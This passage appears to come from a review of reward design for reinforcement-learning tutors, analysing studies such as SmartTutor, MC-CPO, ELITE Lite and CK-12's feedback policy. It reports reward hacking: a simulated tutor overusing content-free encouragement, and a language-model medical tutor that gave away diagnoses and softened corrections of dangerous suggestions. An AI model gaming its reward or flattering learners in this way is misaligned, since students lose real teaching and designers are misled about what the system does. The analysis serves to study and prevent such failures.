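The algorithm repeats this for every state and action until the sets stop changing. Suppose the four policies in the table are four ways to continue from the next state. Step 2 keeps [80, 30] and [30, 80]. Discounting them by γ = 0.9 gives [72, 27] and [27, 72]. If the current action has an immediate reward of 5 for engagement and 0 for learning, adding it gives [72, 32] and [27, 77].

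Step 2 removes Policy C, and no later step can restore it. This does no harm to someone whose preferences really are a weighted sum, because a continuation that is never the best cannot be part of the best overall plan. People with other kinds of preferences never get to see Policy C as an option.

After training, the user supplies the weights. The planner multiplies the stored vectors by these weights and chooses the action with the highest result, so changing the weights doesn't require retraining. With a weight of 1 on learning and 0 on engagement, the method gives the same result as ordinary value iteration on learning alone.

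The drawback is computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of rewards. Barrett and Narayanan expect up to about five rewards to be manageable, and two are easy. They also point out that each reward could have its own discount factor. A tutor could then count learning over months and engagement only to the end of the lesson, if it had data on both.

### Better balance, on recorded play

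Sawyer and colleagues report that the multi-objective policies balanced the two rewards better than policies trained on a single one. They trained and evaluated the planner on records of earlier play, not in a new trial with students. Rowe and colleagues report that a planner trained only on learning gains had already influenced how students solved problems in user studies of Crystal Island.

Some of the advantage follows from the definitions, because the best policy for any given weights can't score lower on that weighted sum than a single-objective policy, as long as both scores come from the same model of students. In the example, a planner that maximises learning alone chooses A, which scores 40 at w = 0.2, while B scores 70. A school would want to know how much learning it would lose for a given gain in engagement. Almost anyone would like a policy that gave up 2 points of learning for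 30 of engagement, but very few would want one that gave up 30 points of learning for 2 of engagement.

Estimates from recorded play are also biased, which matters more when an algorithm keeps the extremes. With a few hundred students, some choices look good because the students who happened to receive them were quick or keen. The algorithm is then more likely to keep vectors on the hull that chance has inflated and to drop those that chance has lowered. Fahid, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning-Based Pedagogical Planning for Narrative-Centered Learning Environments*, warn that evaluations of a new policy on old data can be noisy and unreliable.

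They also built a simulation of Crystal Island in which a planner could try out decisions on simulated students. This planner found a nearly optimal policy, while planners trained only on recorded data fell short even with large datasets. That is a reason for caution about the 2017 result, but not a strong one, because the simulated students followed hand-written rules and the study compared other algorithms, with a single reward.

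A trial with three or four groups could settle much of this. One group would get the policy for learning alone, another the policy for engagement alone, and the rest intermediate policies. If the groups' test scores and questionnaire results came out in the predicted order, the trade-off would be real. If all the groups had similar presence scores, a school could use the learning policy.

### Who should choose the weights?

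With better data, a school could see what each policy leads to, but it would still have to decide which outcome it prefers. Such trade-offs rarely have one right answer, as Ropke (2026) writes in a dissertation on decisions with several objectives. Choosing the weight is a decision about values, and so is choosing the points that make up a single score, such as Deep Thought's penalty for quitting. In the simulation by Fahid and colleagues, a correct diagnosis earns 500 points and a wrong one loses 100. They adapted the game's score, which earlier studies had found to correlate with students' motivation and learning processes. That correlation supports using the score as a measure, but it doesn't show that one right diagnosis should make up for five wrong ones.

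If the planner learns only one policy, the developer usually has to set the weights before training. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, contrasts this with cases where the weights are unknown until later, or where the user picks from a finished set of policies. Convex Hull Value Iteration suits both cases, so a school can make the choice instead and change it later. A class might need more emphasis on learning in the weeks before an exam, and more on engagement when half the students have stopped trying.

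The developer knows best what the scores mean, but may have a commercial interest in engagement. Learners know how the game feels to them, and it takes up their time, but they are less reliable about what helps them learn. Roediger and Karpicke's students, for example, trusted rereading more than testing themselves. Teachers know the class and answer for the results, so they are the most suitable of the three to make the main choice, but a teacher with thirty students can't tune a planner for each of them. The teacher could instead pick two or three acceptable policies and let each student choose among them.

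Any of them would need an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights. A slider for w would be badly misleading in the four-policy example, because moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces free exploration with frequent quizzes, while moving it from 0.51 to 1 changes nothing. Rescaling either score would also shift where the switch happens. Showing the policies themselves would be clearer, with their expected test results, questionnaire scores and a few typical decisions. For example, Teresa might say less under one policy, so students have to find out more for themselves. Sawyer and colleagues took a step in this direction by examining how different weights changed the planner's choice of tutorial actions. Averages aren't enough, however, because an engagement score of 50 could mean that everyone was fairly interested or that half the class was bored.

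Barrett and Narayanan suggest that the method can also work in reverse, inferring someone's weights from their choices. A teacher who picks policy A from the table must have a w of at least 0.5. If the teacher picks C, no weights explain the choice, and the developer should ask what the teacher is trying to protect before training on a weighted sum.

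## A simulated programming tutor that learned to encourage instead of teach

In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained a simulated tutor with a weight of 0.5 on learning and 0.3 on engagement. The tutor spent about a third of its steps on encouragement, which taught the simulated students nothing. A school that chose these weights would presumably think learning matters more, but whether the tutor acts accordingly also depends on the units of the two scores and how easily it can raise each one.

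### SmartTutor and its four versions

SmartTutor teaches Python to simulated students. Its course has 27 concepts, from variables to inheritance, and the program tracks the student's mastery of each one on a scale from 0 to 1. At every step, the tutor chooses one of eight actions. Olukola and Rahimi rated each action by its cognitive demand, meaning how much thinking it requires of the student:

- encouragement: 0
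- simple explanation: 0.2
- hint: 0.3
- detailed explanation: 0.4
- worked example or knowledge check: 0.5
- exercise: 0.8
- challenge: 1.0

Encouragement adds nothing to mastery but gives the largest boost to engagement, up to 0.8. The simulation has three kinds of student. Struggling students start with a mastery of 0.05 and learn at 0.8 times the normal rate, average students start at 0.15, and advanced students start at 0.30 and learn at 1.2 times the normal rate. Confusion can also slow learning, and it does so soonest for struggling students.

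The tutor is a bandit that uses a neural network to estimate the reward of each action from 124 measurements. Olukola and Rahimi compared four versions. The first earned reward for engagement alone and the second for mastery alone. The third had a mixed reward:

reward = 0.3 × engagement + 0.5 × mastery + 0.2 × pedagogy

The pedagogy term scored whether the action suited the student. The fourth version had the same mixed reward plus two rules that limited its choice of actions. Each version taught ten students of each kind for 150 steps each, which makes 4,500 steps per version and 18,000 in total.

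| | Engagement only | Mastery only | Mixed | Mixed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 25.8% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 12.2% |
| Explanations | 19.9% | 67.5% | 18.7% | 25.7% |
| Exercises and challenges | 4.4% | 9.4% | 7.6% | 18.6% |
| Mean cognitive demand | 0.281 | 0.393 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| Mastery gain, struggling students | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Mastery gain, average students | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
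| Mastery gain, advanced students | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.022 |

The gains are so small because they are averages over all 27 concepts. The mixed tutor encouraged students even more often than the tutor rewarded only for engagement.

### Why the smaller weight won

Olukola and Rahimi explain this by multiplying the engagement weight by the boost from encouragement, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. In many states, they argue, this dependable 0.24 is worth more than an uncertain gain in mastery. But the calculation leaves out their own scaling. Before applying the weights, the program multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. They put a typical mastery gain at about 0.01 per step, so the two actions actually compare like this:

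- encouragement: 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72
- a typical teaching step: 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50

So encouragement earns more reward than the teaching step, but only because of the factor of 3, without which it would earn 0.24.

Even 0.01 seems generous for an average step. The mastery-only tutor's students gained about 0.018 per concept, or 0.48 over 27 concepts. Multiplied by 100, that is 48, which closely matches the tutor's reported total reward of 47.5. Spread over 150 steps, the gain is only about 0.003 per step, and the mixed reward pays about 0.16 for it. Encouragement then earns more than four times as much as average teaching. (Teaching steps can also raise or lower engagement, which this comparison ignores.)

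The pedagogy term is too small to offset the higher reward for encouragement. It scores +0.5 for an appropriate action and −1 for an inappropriate one, so after weighting it adds 0.10 to the total reward or subtracts 0.20. The total is still 0.52 for inappropriate encouragement, compared with 0.26 for appropriate teaching with an average gain.

The engagement weight of 0.3 and the mastery weight of 0.5 are nominal. An objective's effective weight also depends on its scale and on how much the tutor's choice can change it. With the mastery weight fixed at 0.5, the engagement weight would have to fall below about 0.21 for a typical teaching step to beat encouragement, and below about 0.07 for an average one. Olukola and Rahimi suspect that any engagement weight above zero might let the tutor exploit encouragement. This is true in states where no available action teaches anything. In other states,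 a small enough weight should prevent it, but they tested only one set of weights.

A designer can catch the problem before training by working out what each action would earn from each term in a few typical states. Dividing each term's score by its usual spread across actions would also bring the effective weights closer to the nominal ones.

The arithmetic explains why the mixed tutor used encouragement so often, but not why it did so more than the engagement-only tutor. That difference may be an accident, because in a related version some sessions settled on a single action, such as 140 worked examples out of 150 steps in one session and 133 encouragements in another. The gap between 32.6% and 25.8% is 306 steps, little more than two sessions like the second one. The engagement-only tutor also doesn't seem to have maximised its reward very well. If encouragement had always brought the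 full boost, repeating it 150 times would have earned 360, but the tutor earned 149. Either the boost was often smaller or the tutor was still learning when the session ended.

### When a tutor hacks its reward

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offered the first formal definition of the problem. It compares the proxy reward with the true reward, which reflects what the designers want. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

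SmartTutor's mixed reward fails this test if mastery is the true reward. Replacing one average teaching step with encouragement raises the mixed reward by about 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56, but the student learns less.

Almost every proxy fails the test. An expected return adds up the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy collects them. A policy that can choose at random can change these frequencies by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues show that, if all such policies are allowed, some change will raise one expected return and lower the other unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of the rewards is constant. A tutor can't learn anything from a constant reward.

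A definition that condemns nearly every reward doesn't help a designer choose between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition should apply only to reasonable proxies and should set a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

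true return of the proxy's best policy < true return of the reference policy

For a tutor, the reference could be a teacher's rules or a random choice of actions. None of the four versions in the SmartTutor study was such a reference, so by this standard the study can't show whether the mixed reward was hackable. The mixed tutor taught less than the mastery-only tutor on average, but it may still have taught more than a tutor that chose actions at random.

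Olukola and Rahimi define reward hacking without needing a reference policy. Under their definition, a tutor hacks its reward if it earns a large share of the highest available reward while often breaking a set of teaching rules. Whether a tutor counts as hacking therefore depends heavily on which rules are in the set.

### Four rules for acceptable teaching

Olukola and Rahimi call their rules constraints:

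- **Prerequisites:** the tutor may teach a concept only if the student's mastery of every prerequisite is at least 0.5.
- **Progress:** over any ten steps, mastery of the concepts the student is ready for but hasn't yet mastered must rise by at least 0.0023 on average.
- **Demand:** the average cognitive demand over any ten steps must be at least 0.4.
- **Coupling:** after the first ten steps, the engagement reward so far must not exceed 1.2 times the mastery reward so far, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

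Only the prerequisite and demand rules were constraints in the usual sense, because the program enforced them while the fourth version ran. The researchers checked the other two afterwards from the records.

The demand rule targets encouragement directly, but it has gaps. A tutor could satisfy it by setting difficult exercises on concepts the student has already mastered, so Olukola and Rahimi also want a progress rule. Because the demand rule applies to an average, a tutor could also follow four challenges with six encouragements and score exactly 0.4.

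The progress threshold was hard to choose in advance. The first attempt, 0.02, was so strict that every version always failed it. Olukola and Rahimi then used the mastery-only tutor's progress to set a threshold that this tutor would pass in 75% of cases. That makes the threshold realistic for the simulation, but it does not show how much progress a student ought to make.

They combined the results in a Reward Hacking Severity Index:

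severity = (total reward / highest total reward) × √((p² + d² + c²) / 3)

Here p, d and c are the shares of cases in which the tutor broke the progress, demand and coupling rules. The index is high only if a tutor earns a lot of reward and often breaks the rules.

| | Engagement only | Mastery only | Mixed | Mixed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke progress rule | 53.8% | 25.0% | 51.7% | 21.4% |
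| Broke demand rule | 70.8% | 39.1% | 58.0% | 5.8% |
| Broke coupling rule | 67.7% | 32.9% | 70.4% | 34.5% |
| Total reward | 148.8 | 47.5 | 78.0 | 64.4 |
| Severity | 0.645 | 0.105 | 0.317 | 0.102 |

Adding the two enforced rules to the mixed reward cut the severity from 0.317 to 0.102, a fall of 68%. Some of this was inevitable, since the program enforced the demand rule and the index counted violations of it. But with only the progress and coupling rules included, the same formula still gives about 0.32 for the mixed tutor and 0.12 for the tutor with the enforced rules.

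Comparisons between tutors with different rewards are less meaningful. The index divides every total by the engagement-only tutor's 148.8, although the totals are in different units. If the researchers had multiplied mastery by 200 instead of 100, the mastery-only tutor's severity would have doubled to 0.21, even if it had taught the same way. The mixed tutors with and without rules had the same reward, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

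Olukola and Rahimi also tried each enforced rule on its own:

| Rules added to the mixed reward | Broke demand rule | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 0.317 |
| Prerequisites only | 68.3% | 0.264 |
| Demand only | 60.4% | 0.240 |
| Both | 5.8% | 0.102 |

Olukola and Rahimi consider the demand rule the more important of the two, because the tutor often got stuck on a single action without it. But the difference in severity between the two single-rule versions was not significant (p = 0.285). Puzzlingly, the demand rule alone did not raise demand. A rule that the program enforces should work whatever the tutor prefers, so the demand filter seems to have worked properly only in combination with the prerequisite rule. They suggest instead that the prerequisite rule made the tutor vary its actions more.

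### Did the rules improve teaching?

Average mastery gains were about a third higher with the rules across the three kinds of student, but with only ten sessions per kind, none of the differences from the mixed tutor was significant (all p > 0.14). The paper's figures also conflict. Its table of average gains puts the tutor with rules ahead for all three kinds of student, but its statistical comparison puts that tutor slightly behind for struggling and average students. The study therefore shows that the rules changed the tutor's behavior, but it doesn't establish whether students learned more.

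The tutor with rules may also have been choosing almost at random. It used encouragement in 12.2% of steps, and a random choice among eight actions would use it in 12.5%. Random choice would also produce an average demand of 0.46, slightly above this tutor's 0.433. Comparing it with a tutor that acts at random would show whether it had learned anything useful or whether the rules had mainly stopped it from following a bad reward.

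Dropping engagement from the reward worked about as well as adding the rules. The mastery-only tutor had a severity of 0.105, against 0.102, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.072). Its students also made similar gains. It did rely heavily on explanations and broke the demand rule in 39.1% of cases. Whether that is a fault depends on the researchers' ratings. If they had rated every action between encouragement and a challenge 20% lower, the tutor with rules would itself have broken the demand rule in 74.4% of cases, because it had been only just meeting the minimum. (This comes from scoring the same sessions again. A tutor running under the new ratings would have had to choose differently.)

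The simulation was bound to favour the mastery-only tutor. Encouragement had no effect on mastery, so the best weight for engagement, as far as learning was concerned, was zero. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that this is a worst case and that well-timed encouragement can help a struggling student to persist. Their students couldn't benefit in this way because every session lasted 150 steps, however the student felt. With a real student who might leave, an encouraging remark that takes one step would pay for itself if it led to more than one additional step of equally good teaching. A bandit wouldn't learn this anyway, since it doesn't count later rewards. (One way to include such effects is to put the risk of dropping out into the reward.)

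The mastery-only tutor had another advantage over real tutors, because the simulator could provide the change in mastery after every action. A real tutor has to estimate mastery from the student's answers, and a policy rewarded for the estimate may learn to raise it without a matching improvement on a later test.

However, similar behaviour has appeared in a more realistic tutor. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a language-model tutor that asks questions to guide groups of medical students towards a diagnosis. In early experiments, rewarding the tutor when the group reached the right diagnosis taught it to give the diagnosis away. Rewarding friendliness made it too agreeable, and it sometimes softened or avoided corrections when a student suggested something dangerous. The developers responded by scoring several aspects of teaching separately and adding a safety veto, so that a pleasant manner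 couldn't make up for a dangerous error.

### Building the rules into training

SmartTutor's rules filtered the tutor's choices but were not part of its reward. In a follow-up, Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, made the progress, demand and coupling rules part of the training itself. Breaking a rule has a cost, and each rule has a budget for that cost and a price λ (lambda), which the algorithm adjusts as it learns:

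new λ = max(0, λ + β × (cost − budget))

Here β sets the size of each adjustment. The tutor maximises engagement minus a weighted sum of penalties. If a penalty exceeds its limit, its weight rises until exceeding the limit no longer increases the total. The designer still has to choose an acceptable limit for each penalty, but the algorithm finds the weights, which avoids the guesswork of setting nominal weights by hand.

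Training a tutor with the rules can work better than filtering its actions afterwards. Suppose a tutor can choose an action that earns a reward of 1 and teaches nothing, or one that earns 0.6 and teaches. Without rules, it learns to choose the first almost every time. If a filter then blocks that action, the tutor earns almost nothing, because it never learned to use the other one. A tutor trained with the rules earns 0.6.

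Olukola and Rahimi also built simulations from the records of two online maths platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and the Chinese platform behind the XES3G5M dataset. Their method increased mastery gains by 18.3% in the first simulation and 54.0% in the second, while reducing the engagement reward by 3.1% and 7.0%. Tutors with a filter or fixed penalties in the reward did no better than tutors without any rules, and the researchers conclude that penalties aren't enough.

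There are reasons to doubt these results. In one simulation, the cost for engagement without learning totaled 27.1, and the engagement reward totaled 34.6. The fixed penalty subtracted all of that cost, so it should have changed what the tutor learned. Yet the published results with and without the penalty are identical to every digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect on training. The XES3G5M results for the tutor without rules also match those of an earlier, purely artificial simulation to every digit they share, although the two simulations were supposed to have different numbers of concepts. The new method met all its budgets in only 20% of runs on XES3G5M and in none on Junyi Academy, even though the budgets, with the permitted tolerance, required costs only about 1% below those of the tutor without rules.

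### A maths guide that could also encourage

A tutor that can encourage children is better tested with real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) built an online activity about volume for children in grades 3 to 5. The children had to work out, in six steps, whether a boat could safely carry a box of chocolates. A friendly monster answered their messages in one of four ways: a direct hint, a guiding prompt, general encouragement, or a smiley face that only acknowledged the message.

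When a child finished or quit, the tutor received this reward:

reward = test gain − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × "helpful" clicks − 8 if the child quit

The test had eight questions, each worth one point. The gain was the number of questions the child got wrong before the activity and right afterwards, with no deduction for questions that went from right to wrong. This makes the reward more stable, but it also counts lucky guesses as learning. A child who had a 50% chance of getting each question right, both before and after the activity, would gain two points on average without learning anything.

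The effective weights are easier to see here than in SmartTutor. About 77 hints cancel one point on the test, and ten clicks on the "helpful" button equal one point. Children with low or medium scores on the first test sent a median of four messages, and those with high scores sent two, so at one click per reply, the typical child's clicks could add at most 0.4 to the reward. In the journal version of the study, Ruan and colleagues (2024) report that clicks were only weakly related to test gains and suggest leaving them out in future.

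Encouragement could increase the tutor's reward only if the child clicked the button, improved on the test or stayed to the end. This is much safer than rewarding encouragement directly.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 269 children to the monster and its story and 70 to a plain version of the task without story, hints or guide. The tutor kept learning throughout the study, and its policy had not settled by the end. The researchers then trained a fixed policy to imitate the tutor's average behaviour and tested it in a second study. The results below exclude children who had taken a test twice.

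| | Study 1: plain | Study 1: guide | Study 2: plain | Study 2: guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 68 | 258 | 18 | 17 |
| Average change in test score | +0.44 | +0.84 | −0.22 | +0.70 |
| Engagement, on a scale from 1 to 4 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| Finished the activity | 92.6% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |

Neither difference in test scores was significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.28). The results looked better for children who had scored 0 to 2 on the first test. With the guide, these children gained an average of 2.02 points in the first study and 2.29 in the second. They also reported more engagement than low scorers using the plain version, 3.29 against 2.67 in the first study and 3.28 against 2.71 in the second. But the difference in test gains for this group was significant only in the second study (p = 0.013), where seven of these children used the guide and five used the plain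 version. That difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The title's claim about lower performers is therefore promising but needs a larger trial.

The first test score and a questionnaire on maths anxiety influenced the fixed policy's choices most. On average, the anxiety score made hints and guiding prompts more likely and encouragement less likely, so the policy didn't fall back on encouragement when children were nervous. Encouragement could still be a reasonable choice at times. When one child asked whether to multiply or divide, the monster only said that it had some ideas and could give a hint if needed. The child went on to solve the problem, though we can't tell from one case whether the reply helped.

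It is hard to say how much of the result comes from reinforcement learning. The children with the guide also had a story, hints and conversation, and they spent an average of about 39 minutes on the task, against 10 with the plain version. Ruan and colleagues doubt that the extra time explains the benefit to low scorers, because other children also spent longer with the guide but gained no more than with the plain version. That argument is reasonable for middle scorers, but the highest scorers had little room to improve. Across all the children in the first study, the plain version produced about twice as much improvement per minute.

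A third group with the same story and a monster that picked its replies at random would isolate the effect of the learned policy. The researchers could also measure how much encouragement helps by comparing how children did after randomly chosen encouragement with how they did after a randomly chosen hint or smiley face.

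## Two tutors that counted students' confidence

The maths guide built by Ruan and colleagues earned a small reward whenever a child clicked "helpful". A tutor can also ask learners how confident they feel, which takes a few seconds. Confidence matters in its own right because people who doubt that they can do something often don't try, but it can rise without any gain in skill. One group of researchers included confidence in the reward of a tutor for counselling skills. Another group, working on a much larger science platform, recorded it as one of seven possible measures of success but left it out of the reward.

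### A coach for difficult conversations

ELITE Lite Counseling teaches future US Army officers to help subordinates with personal and work problems. The learner talks to an animated soldier by choosing remarks from a menu. In one scenario, the soldier asks for a transfer, and the learner has to find out that the real problem is sexual harassment. Each remark is correct, incorrect or mixed. A coach can comment on the last choice or give a hint about the next one. For years the coach had followed hand-written rules and intervened only when the learner made a mistake.

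In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Optimize the Policies of an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2019), Georgila, Core and colleagues replaced these rules with a learned policy. They trained it on records of 93 undergraduates, for whom the coach had decided at random when to speak. A second policy, trained on 72 of these records, chose what kind of question to ask when students reviewed their mistakes after each conversation.

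Students played the harassment scenario twice with the coach and then a different scenario without it. Before and after the session, they took a test and rated their confidence. The test had true-false questions and situational judgement questions, which asked students to rank possible responses to a problem at work. At the end of each scenario, the tutor received this reward:

reward = test gain + confidence gain + score on this scenario + score on the previous one

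The four terms had equal weights but different scales. Test scores ran from 0 to 1, confidence from 1 to 7, and scenario scores from 0 to 20, with one point for each correct remark. One extra correct remark or point of confidence therefore earned as much as raising the test score from 0% to 100%. Georgila and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario scores carried more weight in practice. They had tried other weights, but the resulting policies either never gave guidance or showed no sign of settling. This reason for choosing equal weights is practical and doesn't depend on how much a point of confidence is worth.

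The scenario scores were a doubtful measure of learning because the coach helped in two of the three conversations. *Learning, Adaptive Support, Student Traits, and Engagement in Scenario-Based Learning* (Core, Georgila and colleagues, 2016) compared two versions of the coach with 74 students. One version gave about three times as much guidance as the other (9.3 messages against 2.7). Its students scored higher while the coach was helping, but not in the later scenario without it, and the test showed that they learned no more. Scores with the coach were also unrelated to final test scores. The largest terms in the 2019 reward therefore partly measured performance with help, which favored policies that gave a lot of help.

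### Eight times as much guidance

In autumn 2017, Georgila and colleagues assigned students alternately, in order of arrival, to the learned policy or the old rules. They had usable data for 72 students.

| | Learned policy | Hand-written rules | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 35 | |
| Messages from the coach | 43.2 | 5.2 | < 0.001 |
| Confidence before | 5.56 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Confidence after | 6.09 | 5.62 | 0.02 |
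| Gain in confidence | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gain on the whole test | 0.072 | 0.050 | 0.30 |
| Gain on situational judgement | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.14 |
| Gain on true-false questions | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.72 |

Scenario scores did not differ significantly either. Confidence contributed about twenty times as much as the test to the learned policy's advantage in reward (0.45 versus 0.02).

Before the session, the students were already about 76% of the way up the confidence scale but scored only 61% on the test. Confidence therefore did not have the most room for improvement, although Georgila and colleagues suggest it may have. It would be more accurate to say that confidence was easier to change in a single session.

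A less flattering explanation is that the guidance reassured students without teaching them much. The learned policy sometimes praised correct choices, which the old rules never did, and students who used it rated the coach slightly higher (4.71 against 4.30 out of 6, p = 0.051). The 2016 results also fit this explanation, because students' final confidence correlated strongly with their initial confidence (r = 0.78) and no longer had any clear relation to their test scores.

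But the 2016 figures also raise a doubt about the confidence result itself. Average confidence rose by 0.44 in that study, with no more than about nine messages per student. A rise of 0.53 therefore doesn't seem to require 43 messages, and the 2019 comparison may owe something to an unusually small rise under the old rules. (The 2019 version also made students revisit every mistake, which may have dented their confidence when the coach offered little praise.)

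The trial was also too small to estimate the effect on learning precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the whole test, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly −2 to +6.5 percentage points. At the upper end, the learned policy would have more than doubled the old coach's gain of 5 points. If the true difference in situational judgement were as large as the observed one, a trial would need about 125 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

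Georgila and colleagues propose comparing the policy with a coach that always gives hints and feedback, which would show whether the policy's timing mattered. Adding a group that received only praise would help separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of teaching.

Guidance can teach this kind of skill. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors practise on patients played by a language model. Those who also received feedback, including explanations and alternative replies, got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who only practised did not improve at either, and they became less empathetic. Louie and colleagues suspect that their empathy fell because the simulated patients responded no better to empathy than to its absence. The content of guidance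 may therefore matter more than its amount, but the army tutor's policy could only choose from messages its designers had already written.

There is still a good case for counting confidence. Georgila and colleagues point out that many mistakes in dealing with violence or harassment are omissions, where people know what to do but don't dare to do it. More confidence could be a real improvement for these people even if their skill stayed the same, though it would be harmful in someone who gives bad advice.

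### Learning more and feeling it less

Rewarding a tutor for students' confidence would add noise if confidence were unrelated to learning, and would train the tutor to teach worse if confidence rose as learning fell. Roediger and Karpicke found this inverse relationship with rereading, and *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) found it in physics classes at Harvard.

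The researchers randomly divided 149 students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the same problems in small teams before hearing the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both groups received the same handouts and solutions. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a twelve-question test.

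After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Suppose a tutor had to choose between these two methods, with a reward that combined both measures in standard deviations. If w is the weight on the test and 1 − w the weight on felt learning, the active class's advantage is:

0.46w − 0.56(1 − w) = 1.02w − 0.56

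This is negative for any w below about 0.55. With equal weights, the tutor would choose the lecture.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the gap largely to fluency. Students mistake the ease of following a clear lecture for learning, and they take the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign that they aren't learning. In interviews, 15 of 17 students said the active classes felt disjointed. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning more accurately, which is a problem for a tutor because its users are often beginners.

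Students took the test straight after class, so the study doesn't show what they remembered later. The lead author told Inside Higher Ed that students had liked the active classes but felt even more positive about a highly polished lecture. He said course ratings had risen in each of the dozen Harvard courses he had helped convert to active learning. Ratings at the end of a term may therefore be less misleading than ratings after one class.

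Learning and the feeling of learning do not always diverge. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar experiment with 146 medical students. Active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations and felt learning by 0.56, so any weighting of the two would have favoured active sessions. These students had worked in teams the year before and spent only a minute or two on each question, which may have made the sessions easier.

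Felt learning is hard to use in a reward because, across these two results, it moved with actual learning in one setting and against it in the other. Designers therefore can't simply give it a negative weight. Confidence in one's ability to handle a conversation also differs from a feeling of having learned a lot, so we can't use the physics result to judge whether the army tutor's students were overconfident.

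A tutor could instead ask students to predict their score on the next unaided test and earn reward when the prediction is close. This would favour accurate confidence over high confidence. The tutor would still need a separate reward for learning, because a student who had learned nothing could correctly predict a score of zero.

### Seven measures for a million students

For *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) worked with CK-12, a non-profit that offers free online science courses. When a student answers a practice question incorrectly, the system can show a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words. It can also remove a wrong option, reveal the first letter of the answer or offer no help. The student then tries again.

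The designers wanted to increase knowledge and engagement, but could observe neither directly. With their help, Schmucker and colleagues listed seven measures that the system could calculate from its records:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Second attempt | Whether the student gets the question right after the help |
| Next question | Whether the student gets the next question right |
| Later questions | The share of later questions the student gets right first time |
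| Ability | An estimate based on first answers throughout the session |
| Session success | Whether the student reaches ten correct answers |
| Response time | Average time per later question |
| Confidence | The student's own rating from 1 to 3 at the end of the session |

Confidence correlated very weakly with the other six. Schmucker and colleagues suggest this may be because the system gives harder questions to students who do well. A student who has improved could finish the session feeling no more capable than before. On a platform like this, rewarding confidence could penalise help that moved students to harder material.

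Ability was closer to what the designers wanted, since help that merely gives away an answer doesn't improve it directly. But it is a noisy measure. It reflects a whole session, and one hint has only a small influence on that. In the biology course, the average gap between the best and worst forms of help for a question was 0.23 for success on the second attempt, with a variance of 0.221. For ability, the gap was 0.302 and the variance 3.621. A standard calculation of sample size shows how much this matters:

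students needed per form of help ≈ 15.7 × variance / gap²

By this calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 66 students for the second attempt and 620 for ability. The true figures are probably higher, because chance exaggerates the difference between the options that look best and worst. The course had about 420 observations for each form of help, which was plenty for the second attempt but too few for ability.

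### Combining a quick measure with a better one

Schmucker and colleagues combined the two measures:

reward = 0.4 × success on the second attempt + 0.6 × ability

They chose the weights with subject experts after comparing eleven combinations on 178 biology questions for which the help had a detectable effect on ability. Under a policy trained on ability alone, students' estimated ability was 0.332 and 60.6% of their second attempts were correct. With the combined reward, ability was the same and 63.7% of second attempts were correct. Training on second attempts alone raised that figure to 67.2% but lowered ability to 0.250. The combined reward therefore improved second attempts without visibly reducing ability, although the ability estimates were imprecise.

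The measures disagreed on one question, about proteins attached to only one side of a cell membrane. After a paragraph that practically stated the answer, 77% of second attempts were correct, compared with 69% after a hint that "mono-" means single. But students who saw the hint had a higher average ability for the session, at 0.195 compared with 0.088. The hint also had the higher combined reward, at 0.394 compared with 0.363.

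That difference could easily be due to chance. Schmucker and colleagues therefore added a fallback rule. For each question, the program defaults to the form of help with the best record on second attempts. It uses the form with the best combined reward only if that reward is significantly higher than the default's. In this example, the published margins of error imply that the program would choose the paragraph, even though the hint had the higher combined reward.

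This is a sensible response to noise, but it means the choice often depends on whichever measure is easiest to estimate. The final policy chose a paragraph for about half of the biology questions and revealed the first letter for about a third of the typed-answer questions. A first letter makes a second attempt easier, but it isn't obvious that it teaches any science. In the biology data, success on a second attempt had a correlation of 0.27 with ability and only 0.04 with success on the next question.

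### The trial in 166,000 practice sessions

Between April and July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned practice sessions to the learned policy or to randomly chosen help. The table lists results for random help first, then the learned policy.

| Course | Correct second attempts | Ability | Sessions reaching ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 0.87 → 1.01 | 67.6% → 71.2% |
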